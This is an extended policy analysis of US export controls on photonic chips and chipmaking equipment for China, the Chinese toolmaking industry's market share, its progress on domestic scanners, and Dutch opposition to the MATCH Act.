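Much of Washington's interest in photonic chips goes back to more dramatic claims from 2021 to 2023, which CSIS collected. In 2021, Lightelligence advertised PACE as 25 to 100 times faster than Nvidia's leading GPU in certain tasks. The company later claimed that its Hummingbird accelerator, which joined 28 nm chips with optical links, beat competitors, but it published no figures. Lightmatter said its 90 nm photonic chips, paired with 12 nm electronics, outperformed the A100 in some AI tasks. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported that their ACCEL chip, made by SMIC on a decades-old 180 nm process, ran 3,000 times faster than a top GPU and used 4 million times less energy in certain computer-vision tasks.

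John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 27 October. They asked Commerce to consider both investigating China's leading photonics companies and adding silicon photonics equipment and products to the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi argued mainly that photonics could make the October 2022 controls irrelevant. They cited experts who expected photonic chips to compute 1,000 times faster than electronic ones, and pointed to Huawei's investment, China's five-year plan and a remark by Xi Jinping that photonics was an industry where China could break through first. Measured results since then do not support a general 1,000-fold gain. Their evidence of Chinese interest in the technology was better, and since China pays for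 SMIC's expensive 7 nm chips, it might also pay for photonic processors that are merely adequate.

The letter's most concrete example weakens the case for controlling tools. Sintone, a Beijing company, had said that its photonic production line used materials and equipment already available in China. If that is true, new restrictions would come too late for that line, and if it isn't, the line is less of a threat than the letter suggests. Nine months earlier, CSIS had described the line's status as unclear.

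CSIS was more cautious about the technology in general, judging that photonic chips would probably work alongside electronic ones and that optical computing was "possibly years, if not decades away". It also warned Washington not to assume that a lack of advanced tools would hold China back permanently, and noted that the controls could push China to spend more on alternatives.

Commerce has done little in public since. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Restricting Export of Photonic Semiconductor Tech to China* reports that a spokesperson said only that the department had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels". The next big equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), came five weeks later and created no category for photonic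 chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes the bureau as relatively inactive for most of the following year and a half. No public rule since then appears to have given photonic equipment its own entry.

Commerce treats photonic chips as sensitive when it awards subsidies. Companies that take money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, face limits on expanding in China, with exceptions for many older chips. Silicon photonic chips don't count as older chips under these exceptions because they are on a list of semiconductors critical to national security, which CustomsMobile's *Semiconductors critical to national security* reproduces.

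### How photonic tools are classified

An ordinary chipmaking tool keeps the same classification when a photonic fab buys it. According to the 2024 letter, some photonics equipment probably falls under entry 6A005, which covers lasers and related optical equipment, but this is only a small part of the field. Photonic chips themselves probably fit no entry, according to the same letter.

Existing rules already cover some of the specialised tools. Multilateral control lists have long included reactors for growing indium phosphide and similar materials, so exporters need a licence to send one to China. A US control list entry covers certain multi-chamber machines for growing silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below, and some of these could grow the germanium for detectors.

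### Three ways to write a rule

The broadest option is to control every tool that a photonic fab might use. The controls would have to cover nearly all new machines, because several established photonic lines run on 200 mm wafers, which the 300 mm rule discussed earlier would miss. Those machines accounted for about $28 billion of the five largest toolmakers' 2024 sales in China. If the companies recovered between a quarter and three quarters of that from other customers, they would lose $7–21 billion a year in sales.

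Very little of that equipment would make photonic chips. Suppose the world bought 100 million transceivers a year, each with a 50 mm² photonic chip, and half the chips on every wafer worked. A 300 mm wafer would then yield about 650 good chips, and 13,000 wafers a month would supply the whole world. SMIC's capacity in 2025 was equivalent to about 440,000 wafers of that size a month, so if it had the right process, it could make all the chips with 3 percent of its capacity.

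Optical computing would take more wafers. About 165 of Lightmatter's optical cores fit on a 300 mm wafer, enough for 41 processors. Matching the arithmetic speed of a million Nvidia H100s would take about 15 million processors, or 30,000 wafers a month for a year if every core worked. That is only about 7 percent of SMIC's capacity, but real yields would be lower, so it would take more wafers than this. Each processor would also need 12 nm electronics, which are made on the kind of advanced line that the United States already restricts.

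China therefore has enough ordinary machines for a large photonics industry, even if it can't buy more. A ban on new tools would slow a photonic breakthrough only if Chinese fabs were too busy making other chips to switch to photonics.

A second option, an end-use rule for fabs that make photonic chips, would cost toolmakers far less. In 2021 SMIC budgeted $8.87 billion for a 28 nm fab in Shanghai with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. At the same cost per wafer of capacity, a photonic fab big enough to supply chips for all the world's transceivers would cost about $1.2 billion, including around $900 million for equipment. That equipment spending equals about 2 percent of the five toolmakers' 2024 sales in China, and the fab would buy most of the equipment only once.

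Controlling photonic tools is difficult because contract chipmakers often make many kinds of chip on the same line. A fab could order an etcher for power chips and later run photonic wafers through it. The rule would also need to define a photonic chip. A broad definition could cover camera sensors, medical devices and the laser-ranging systems in cars, while one limited to AI would require the toolmaker to know where its customer's customer planned to use the chip.

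The third option is to control only specialised tools, such as reactors for indium phosphide, machines that bond it to silicon, and equipment for aligning fibres and testing optical circuits. The companies that make these tools are small compared with ASML. The German company Aixtron, a leading maker of the reactors, had worldwide sales of about €630 million in 2024. Total losses would probably be at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

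For a small company, though, that could be a large part of its income. Aixtron's reactors also make LEDs, power chips and solar cells for satellites, so a stricter rule would lose it customers outside photonics too. The control may also come too late for one important segment, the machines that assemble and test photonic chips. In 2025, the Chinese company RoboTechnik completed its purchase of ficonTEC, a German company that is a leading maker of these machines.

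| Rule | Toolmakers' exposed sales | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All new mature-node tools | About $28 billion a year | China already has enough ordinary tools for photonics |
| Ordinary tools, photonic fabs only | Around $1 billion, mostly once | A fab can switch a tool from other chips to photonic ones |
| Specialised tools only | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Existing rules cover some already, and a Chinese company owns one leading supplier |

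The third option gives the best value for a government that wants to slow Chinese photonics specifically. Lasers are harder to make than waveguides, and Chinese companies still depend on foreign suppliers for some of the best lasers.

### Chinese modules in American data centres

A rule on tools would do little immediate damage to American data centres, because Innolight and other Chinese module makers could keep using their existing machines. Innolight also gets silicon photonic chips from Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract chipmaker.

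Controls on photonic *products*, which the 2024 letter also requested, would be more dangerous. 권 (2026) reports in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* that Chinese companies make few of the advanced components in their transceivers and rely on foreign suppliers for some key parts. American cloud companies buy many of the finished modules. If Washington stopped American companies from selling lasers to Innolight, it could leave Microsoft short of transceivers. Coherent and Lumentum, the main American makers of these lasers, would lose laser sales, although they compete with Innolight in modules and might win some of its customers.

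Estimates of China's share of the transceiver market vary with the method. The research firm Counterpoint puts it at about two thirds of units shipped and about 60 percent of revenue from data-communication modules. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives 56 percent. Seven of the ten largest suppliers in 2025 were Chinese, according to a ranking cited in *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了，白宫已经被厂商“围攻* (王, 2026). Innolight alone had revenue of $5.7 billion that year, more than half of it from the United States.

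A dispute over imports gives some idea of what losing these suppliers would cost. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration wanted to ban new models of Chinese transceivers because it feared Beijing could use them to steal data or disrupt data centres. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting the ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, reported that American cloud companies might pay for it.

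Microsoft and other companies lobbied against the plan. A lawyer for their trade group told Reuters that AI chips the companies had already bought "could just sit there" until transceivers arrived. A company that writes off $10 billion of AI chips evenly over four years loses about $200 million for each month they sit idle, not counting lost income. The trade group has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but alternatives are scarce. According to 王, the research firm Cignal AI estimates that manufacturers elsewhere would need years to replace the leading Chinese suppliers. One new American venture to make 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules has a planned investment of just $45 million.

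The FCC left transceivers out of a rule on equipment approvals that it completed in September (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). But it was still working on a ban in November, according to AsiaOne. One version would apply only to modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second, which manufacturers don't expect to make in volume until 2028. That would give American suppliers about two years to expand and would not affect the modules that data centres buy today.

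Export controls on lasers or photonic chips could use a similar threshold. Without one, they would reduce American data centres' supply of these parts before Coherent and Lumentum could make up the difference. China requires licences for exports of indium phosphide, which American laser makers need, so it could respond by restricting those exports.

### Universities and shared pilot lines

Export controls can also restrict what researchers tell each other. Under US rules, a university that gives controlled technical information to a foreign student in the United States has made a "deemed export" to the student's home country. The rule doesn't apply to students with permanent residence, but people on temporary visas earn about half of American engineering doctorates, and many of them come from China.

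Most academic work escapes these rules through the fundamental-research exemption. The exemption covers information from research if the researchers intend to publish it and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A student can therefore usually help design a new modulator, discuss the results and publish them without a licence.

The exemption has important limits in photonics. It covers the results of research but not all of the inputs. A photonic fab normally gives its users a design kit containing confidential details of its manufacturing process, and those details aren't exempt just because the user is a university. Physical goods aren't exempt either, so a laboratory that sends a controlled chip to a partner in another country may need a licence. A project can also lose the exemption if a company funding it has the right to block publication.

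The effect on researchers therefore depends heavily on whether Commerce lists photonic tools or photonic chips. Listing tools would mainly control knowledge of how to build them. A student who runs an etcher would rarely receive that knowledge, though an engineer who installs and repairs the machine might. If Commerce listed chips, the confidential recipes for making waveguides and detectors, which photonics students work with every day, could become controlled technology.

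Controls would burden shared pilot lines most. AIM Photonics, a publicly funded centre in New York State, runs a 300 mm line where universities and small companies put their designs on the same wafer. A full set of masks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so sharing is often the only way a small group can afford to make a chip. But one customer's wait for a licence can delay everyone else on the wafer. If each of 30 designs had a 5 percent chance of needing a licence, nearly four runs in five would include at least one that did. The operator would then have to wait or leave that design out. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in 2025 and early 2026.

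Small photonics companies would face similar delays when they sent designs to foreign fabs, and how often they did would depend on which countries the rule covered. A 2024 Bureau of Industry and Security rule on quantum computers and some chipmaking items required licences worldwide, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. If the bureau treated photonic chips the same way, an American start-up might need a licence to send its designs to a foreign fab only if the fab's country hadn't adopted such controls.

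The quantum rule also offers a way to protect research. It let American employers share much of the newly controlled quantum technology with foreign staff without individual licences if they kept records and reported to BIS. A similar arrangement for photonics would spare universities most of the delays, though they would still have to pay for the paperwork. Large universities have export-control offices that could handle the extra work, but a start-up with ten employees would probably have to hire a lawyer.

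## Would wider controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

A ban on foreign equipment would force Chinese fabs to buy only from Chinese toolmakers. Those toolmakers would gain sales and experience, but they would also lose access to foreign parts, engineers and machines to copy. For etching, deposition and cleaning tools, the gains would probably outweigh the losses. A ban would do much less to speed up Chinese lithography, where toolmakers already have willing buyers but lack good machines to sell.

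### How a ban could help, and how it could hurt

Toolmakers learn much of their trade inside their customers' fabs. An etcher that works well in the laboratory can still fail in production, where it must give the same result on thousands of wafers a week. The toolmaker finds the faults by watching the machine run, then fixes them in the next version. But a bad tool ruins wafers, so a fab that can buy a proven machine from Lam has little reason to try a newcomer's on its production line.

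If a ban cut off proven foreign machines, Chinese fabs would have to accept Chinese ones and help improve them. Chinese toolmakers would get money for research, along with production data they couldn't get any other way. This should happen first with mature-node tools, where Chinese machines are closest to foreign quality and fabs would give up the least by switching.

The same ban would make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to build good machines. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell them parts and expert advice, according to CSIS. American companies no longer legally can. Foreign toolmakers also train their customers' staff, and industry sources told CSIS that this sometimes included contract research on advanced processes. Chinese companies have also taken foreign machines apart to copy them, which they couldn't do with machines they never received.

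Controls on scanners could also reduce Chinese toolmakers' sales, because a fab that can't get scanners for a 28 nm line won't buy Chinese etchers for that line either.

### How much of their home market Chinese toolmakers have

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown, but estimates for 2023 differ by a factor of four. CSIS calculated 9.6 percent and also cited 15 percent from Bernstein, a research firm. The House Select Committee put the share at 14 percent, and Reinsch and colleagues put it at 40 percent.

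Bernstein's updated estimate, in *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), puts the share at 21 percent in 2025. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a similar figure. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

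| Estimate | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee | 6% | – | – | 14% | – | – |
| CSIS | – | – | – | 9.6% | – | – |
| Bernstein | – | – | – | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| Yole Group | – | 8% | – | – | – | 23% |
| Reinsch and colleagues | – | – | 21% | 40% | – | – |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | – | – | – | – | 25% | 35% |

Much of the disagreement over Chinese toolmakers' market share comes from whether sources count spending or machines. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports a Chinese research firm's figures for both. Chinese toolmakers received about 23 percent of the money Chinese fabs spent on equipment in 2025 but made 35 percent of the machines. If both figures describe the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible, because the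 foreign total includes nearly all the expensive lithography machines.

The 35 percent figure more likely covers the machines that Chinese fabs installed during 2025 than all the machines already in them. The source describes it as a share of all the machines, up from 25 percent a year earlier. But if the number of machines grew by a fifth in 2025, about 85 percent of the new ones would have had to be Chinese-made for the share to rise that much, which is hard to believe.

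The 40 percent that Reinsch and colleagues gave for 2023 doesn't fit any of the later estimates by value. It may also count machines or contracts. On Yole's figures, the share by value has risen by nearly 4 percentage points a year since 2021. Yole expects it to reach 39 percent by 2030, a slightly slower rise.

The average hides large differences between tools. These are Bernstein's estimates for 2025:

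| Type of tool | Chinese share of home market | Growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 31% | 37% |
| Deposition | 27% | 67% |
| Doping (adding atoms that change how silicon conducts) | 13% | 86% |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% | 63% |
| Polishing | – | 33% |
| Cleaning | – | 8% |
| Lithography and tracks | Low single digits | Little progress |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* puts Chinese companies' share of lithography at about 18 percent. That figure may be based on the number of machines instead of their value, or it may include simpler lithography machines for packaging chips. Chinese companies can't have supplied 18 percent of the scanners that matter for 28 nm chips, because no Chinese scanner of that kind was in production in 2025.

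Even in their stronger segments, Chinese companies sell mostly simpler tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they increased their share of the world deposition market from 2 to 7 percent between 2019 and 2024. But they had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build films one layer of atoms at a time and are needed to make the most advanced chips.

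### The plan came before the controls

China wanted its own chipmaking tools long before the United States restricted them. A government plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In 2015 a roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme set targets for equipment:

- half of all equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020;
- 30 percent of equipment for 20–14 nm processes by 2025;
- a domestic immersion scanner by 2025;
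- a domestic EUV machine by 2030.

The current series of American chip controls began in April 2018, with restrictions on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. By then a Chinese state investment fund had already bought into AMEC, one of the country's two leading makers of etching tools. The other, Naura, received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, a year before the first major American rule on chipmaking equipment.

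CSIS uses this history to argue that the controls didn't cause the growth of Chinese toolmaking. Its main evidence is that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had simply caused a boom, we would expect spending to have grown faster after 2021. One possible explanation for the slowdown is that the shocks of 2018–2020 had already raised Chinese demand for domestic tools about as far as it could go, so the later controls mainly made foreign help harder to get. Another is that fabs were spending their money stockpiling foreign machines.

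These data can't settle the question. Small, fast-growing companies nearly always slow down in percentage terms as they get bigger, whatever the policy. CSIS also had no figures for SMEE, China's best-known maker of lithography machines, or Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, because they don't publish any. Huawei had more reason than almost any other Chinese company to respond to the controls.

CSIS also points to industries that America never restricted. China dominates production of solar cells and the machines that make them. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and its suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese rivals. So selling freely to China doesn't necessarily prevent Chinese competitors from emerging, and foreign companies can help train them.

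CSIS thinks no American policy would persuade China to stop developing its own chipmaking tools. It thinks Beijing sees these tools the way it would see an American offer to sell it nuclear submarines. China would buy the submarines, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, because it wouldn't trust the offer to last.

This argument is convincing about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese fabs. A navy buys the submarines its government chooses, while a commercial fab also wants high yields and low costs. Reinsch and colleagues note that Chinese chipmakers often ignored the official goal and bought much of their equipment abroad. The roadmap called for Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020, but that year they had about 6 percent of the whole market by the Select Committee's count. The two figures don't cover quite the same tools,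 but the shortfall was clearly large, and most fabs had not switched to Chinese tools despite years of policy and subsidy.

### Fabs that stopped relying on American tools

YMTC, the flash-memory maker, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US control applied to the company. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and YMTC formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

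CSIS cites this as evidence that Chinese companies were acting on fear of future controls, not on the controls they faced. But that fear came from the controls Washington had imposed on ZTE a year earlier. The episode shows that controls on one company, or even just the threat of a ban, can change what other companies buy. The MATCH Act has been before Congress since April 2026, so part of its effect on Chinese buyers has probably already happened, and dropping the bill wouldn't undo it.

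An investor in YMTC told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company uses a Chinese tool if one works, and otherwise looks for a foreign tool from outside the United States. If it finds neither, it develops the tool with a Chinese supplier, the investor said. Tom's Hardware reports that at least half of the equipment in YMTC's third fab in Wuhan is Chinese. The company is aiming for up to 70 percent in its fourth fab (Wang 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*), but it still depends on foreign tools for advanced flash memory (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

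Reinsch and colleagues call this practice "design-out" and think it has spread through the industry. They cite an analysis in which Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of equipment tenders from Chinese contract chipmakers in the first eight months of 2023. Some foreign toolmakers are also adapting to it. One industry source described a Japanese company that was removing American parts from its machines and advertising the fact. Other sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were asking suppliers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

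Toolmakers' sales figures support a weaker version of the claim. According to Bernstein, Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew by 25 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with 15 percent for Lam and 12 percent for Applied. All three sell etching and deposition tools. Lin and colleagues conclude that Chinese fabs cared more about getting rid of American tools than about buying Chinese ones.

But KLA is American too, and its sales in China grew by 28 percent a year, faster than Tokyo Electron's. Chinese companies offered few alternatives to its inspection tools. In 2025 Lam's sales in China rose by 36 percent while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20 percent. Bernstein attributes this mainly to new advanced-logic fabs, where Lam is strong. Chinese fabs evidently prefer to avoid American tools but still buy them when the alternatives are worse.

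The MATCH Act would press allies to join American controls. Joint controls protect American companies from allied competitors, but they also stop Chinese fabs from buying allied tools instead, which gives Chinese toolmakers a bigger boost than American controls alone.

### Half of new equipment must be Chinese

Beijing is also pushing chipmakers to buy Chinese tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers adding capacity must buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese companies. Officials haven't published the rule. According to StratNews Global's *China Enforces 50% Local Equipment Rule for Chipmakers*, a company seeking approval to build or expand a fab must prove through its procurement tenders that it meets the threshold.

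According to Modern Diplomacy's *China Mandates 50% Domestic Equipment Rule for Chipmakers to Accelerate Self-Reliance* (2025), officials generally reject applications that fall short, but make exceptions where supplies are tight and are more flexible about advanced lines. In the long term, they want fabs to use only Chinese equipment. TrendForce (2026) reports a target of 70 percent for mature processes by 2027.

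Chinese toolmakers received only 21 to 23 percent of equipment spending in 2025, so the rule can't yet apply to everything fabs buy. It presumably excludes replacement machines for existing lines, and many projects may have exemptions. Officials might also measure the domestic share by number of machines rather than by spending, which would make the threshold easier to meet.

The 50 percent rule seems to be working. Naura recently got its etching tools running on a 14 nm line and is now testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, according to GDN Online. One of the people who described the tests said the rule had sped up Naura's progress by forcing the company to improve. This is only one person's account, but if it is right, a foreign ban would help Chinese toolmakers in the same way.

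It also means Chinese toolmakers already have many guaranteed customers. Wider controls would mostly give them the other half of the mature-node market, and they will get part of that anyway if Beijing raises the threshold.

### Record sales and falling margins

Chinese toolmakers had record revenues in 2025, but competition reduced what they kept. Tom's Hardware collected these results:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Growth | Gross margin |
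|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 27.1 billion yuan in nine months | 6.05 billion in all of 2020 | 41.4%, down 2.8 points |
| AMEC | 12.4 billion yuan | 37% | 39.2%, down 1.9 points |
| Piotech | 4.2 billion yuan in nine months | Nearly doubled | – |
| ACM Research | $901 million | 15% | 44.4%, down 5.7 points |

The pattern continued in the first half of 2026. Nine of the ten listed companies examined in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) grew by 14 to 49 percent, but margins mostly didn't rise. The two largest jumps in profit came largely from items unrelated to selling equipment.

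Chinese toolmakers are mainly undercutting each other. The head of their trade association says dozens of them make similar products, with more than 10 or even 20 competing in many categories and about 10 in lithography (Yicai Global, *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). Naura and AMEC have started to buy smaller rivals.

A ban might let Chinese toolmakers charge more, because fabs could no longer threaten to buy from Lam. But it wouldn't stop the price wars between Chinese suppliers, or the waste of ten companies each trying to develop the same machine. Mergers would probably free up more money for research than a ban would.

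The companies aren't short of customers either. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that they have record orders running into 2027 and that a shortage of components could delay deliveries. A ban that took effect in 2027 would therefore give many of them orders they couldn't fill for some time. If the ban also covered components, it would worsen the shortage.

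### Immersion scanners and EUV

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography scanners. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

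The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML sold China roughly 90 immersion scanners in 2024. If each Chinese machine handled half as many wafers an hour as an ASML scanner, which is only a guess, the 20 planned for 2027 would do the work of ten of ASML's.

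They may also be less reliable. Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan similarly said that building a handful of scanners is much easier than building ones that align accurately over thousands of wafer runs.

Still, China has moved faster than some forecasters expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce immersion scanners at commercial scale until the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Twenty machines a year isn't commercial scale by ASML's standards, but the predicted date now looks too late. But the 2015 roadmap called for a domestic immersion scanner before 2025, so the project is more than a year behind Beijing's plan.

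The scanner may also depend on foreign parts. According to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), China's flagship DUV machine uses a type of Zeiss lens sold only to ASML. The lenses may have come from ASML machines or spare parts already in China. If so, sales of older scanners have helped China build a competitor, and an earlier ban would have slowed that work. But China already owns hundreds of ASML scanners, so a ban in 2027 would come late.

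SMEE, by contrast, claims that Chinese companies supply more than 90 percent of the key components in its own lithography machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages can mislead, because a scanner with hundreds of Chinese parts and one foreign lens still can't work without the lens.

China is much further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype machine but was years from production. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver hundreds. A weak source exposes wafers too slowly for a fab to make money. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the start-up's source three to five years from mass production, and *China talks up EUV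 progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious.

China's work on EUV machines shows that a ban doesn't automatically produce a quick substitute, but also that it doesn't stop China from trying to build one. With ASML shut out since 2019, any Chinese company that built a good EUV machine would have had the whole domestic market to itself, but nobody in China yet makes one that a fab can use.

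### Telling the effect of controls from the effect of subsidies

Many people in the industry, including the insiders who spoke to Yicai, think the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking, and CSET thinks they almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. But subsidies grew over the same period, and the worldwide equipment shortage has recently pushed more Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers, as 이 notes. A rising market share alone can't show which cause mattered most.

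The best test would compare how quickly different fabs switched to Chinese tools. Suppose that SMIC and a chipmaker not on the Entity List both bought cleaning tools for 65 nm lines in 2021 and again in 2023. If SMIC switched to Chinese suppliers much faster, controls would be a likely reason, since subsidies to the toolmakers would have made Chinese tools cheaper for both. Researchers could use tender records to make this comparison for many tools. They would need data from before the 50 percent rule, which pushes every fab toward Chinese tools, and they would have to allow for extra state support to SMIC.

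Comparing types of tool is easier but less reliable. Lithography has faced some of the strictest controls and made the least progress by market share, so controls don't determine the pace on their own. CSIS cites Bernstein's finding that the difficulty of the technology predicts progress better than the strictness of controls does. But progress on a hard technology could have been even slower without controls.

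A third test is whether American toolmakers lost more sales than Japanese ones, as they should have if American controls drove the change. CSET's worldwide figures for 2019 to 2024 are mixed. In polishing tools, Chinese companies gained 8 percentage points of market share while American ones lost 7. In deposition, the American share barely changed, and China's gain roughly matched Japan's loss. However, these figures aren't specific to China, where the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron did well.

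Polishing tools are also a small test of whether losing American parts slows a toolmaker down. Hwatsing accounts for almost all of China's progress in these tools, and the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2024. Chinese companies' sales of polishing tools still grew by 33 percent in 2025, so the listing did no obvious immediate harm. Hwatsing may have been using stockpiled parts, however, so a slowdown could come later.

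Even with good data, researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of controls from those of subsidies, because Beijing sets its subsidies partly in response to controls. Chinese leaders treated the ZTE case as a turning point and afterwards told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. A study that held subsidies constant would leave out the effect that controls have by prompting more subsidies.

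### How much a ban might speed things up

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale for mature-node tools. A ban on all new 300 mm tools would have covered about $26 billion of the five big toolmakers' sales in China in 2024. If Chinese toolmakers took over a fifth of those sales, they would gain about $5 billion a year, roughly what Naura earned in 2025.

China's equipment market was worth perhaps $47 billion in 2024, if the five companies' $38 billion was about four fifths of it. An extra $5 billion in sales would raise Chinese toolmakers' share of that market by about 11 percentage points. They would otherwise need about three years to gain that much at their recent pace of nearly 4 points a year.

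Three years is probably too high for the first year or two of a ban, because order books are full, and too low for a ban that lasted a decade. Chinese companies would also have won some of these orders anyway because of the 50 percent rule. Market share is an imperfect measure of quality, since a fab with no alternative will buy a mediocre tool. But a fab that runs thousands of Chinese etchers and deposition tools will help improve them, and some of those improvements will carry over to advanced chips because many of the tools can be used for both mature and advanced nodes.

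By contrast, wider controls seem unlikely to do much to speed up Chinese production of immersion scanners. Aishengna could sell every machine it plans to make in 2027 even if ASML kept selling to China, because SMIC wants a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. A ban would add customers that Aishengna couldn't serve for years. More money wouldn't help much either, because a state-owned company that Beijing regards as a priority is unlikely to be short of it.

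A ban could still help Aishengna. Chinese fabs now have little reason to run an unproven scanner on an important production line when they own ASML machines that work. If ASML stopped servicing those machines, fabs would have to rely on the Chinese scanner sooner, and its engineers would learn faster from its failures. A servicing ban would therefore speed up Chinese lithography more than a sales ban would, though the fabs would lose a lot of production in the meantime.

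## How would allied governments and China respond?

The Dutch government has spent the second half of 2026 trying to stop the MATCH Act. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The Netherlands already restricts what ASML may sell to China, and its main complaint is about who sets those restrictions.

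### A Dutch machine under American law

Suppose ASML builds an immersion scanner in Veldhoven, with German lenses, and sells it to a fab in Shanghai. The machine never enters the United States, and today Dutch officials decide whether it can be exported. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands a few months to adopt controls that match the American ones. If it didn't, the foreign direct product rule would apply, and the scanner would also need an American licence because it contains American technology. American officials would normally refuse, and ASML could not then legally ship the scanner even with a Dutch licence.

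The United States has claimed this kind of power before, but its current product rules exempt goods shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. The Act would end that exemption for any ally that missed the deadline.

A company that ignored the rule could face fines, seizure of its assets or the loss of American technology, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ASML couldn't survive long without American technology, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its scanners in San Diego. But the US government would be reluctant to cut ASML off, since Intel, Micron and TSMC's fabs in Arizona all need its machines. Fines would probably be enough. ASML has factories, staff and large customers in the United States, so it would almost certainly obey American law even if the Dutch government said it didn't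 have to.

The Dutch have already been through a smaller version of this dispute. The United States controlled exports of two older ASML immersion scanners from 2023 until 2024, when the Dutch government added them to its own control list. ASML still needed permission to sell the machines, but it now applied to the Dutch government. This suggests that the Dutch will accept quite strict limits if they can issue the licences themselves.

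### The Dutch campaign and its European support

In May, the Dutch government answered parliament's first questions about the bill (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026). It said then, and has maintained since, that each country is responsible for its own export controls. In June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington and met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). It was the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

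Dutch criticism sharpened in November, when it became likely that Congress would attach the bill to the annual defence bill. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing. The next day Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Parliament then called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", as Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reported. A week later it decided to write to Congress directly, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) called an unusual step for one parliament to take with another.

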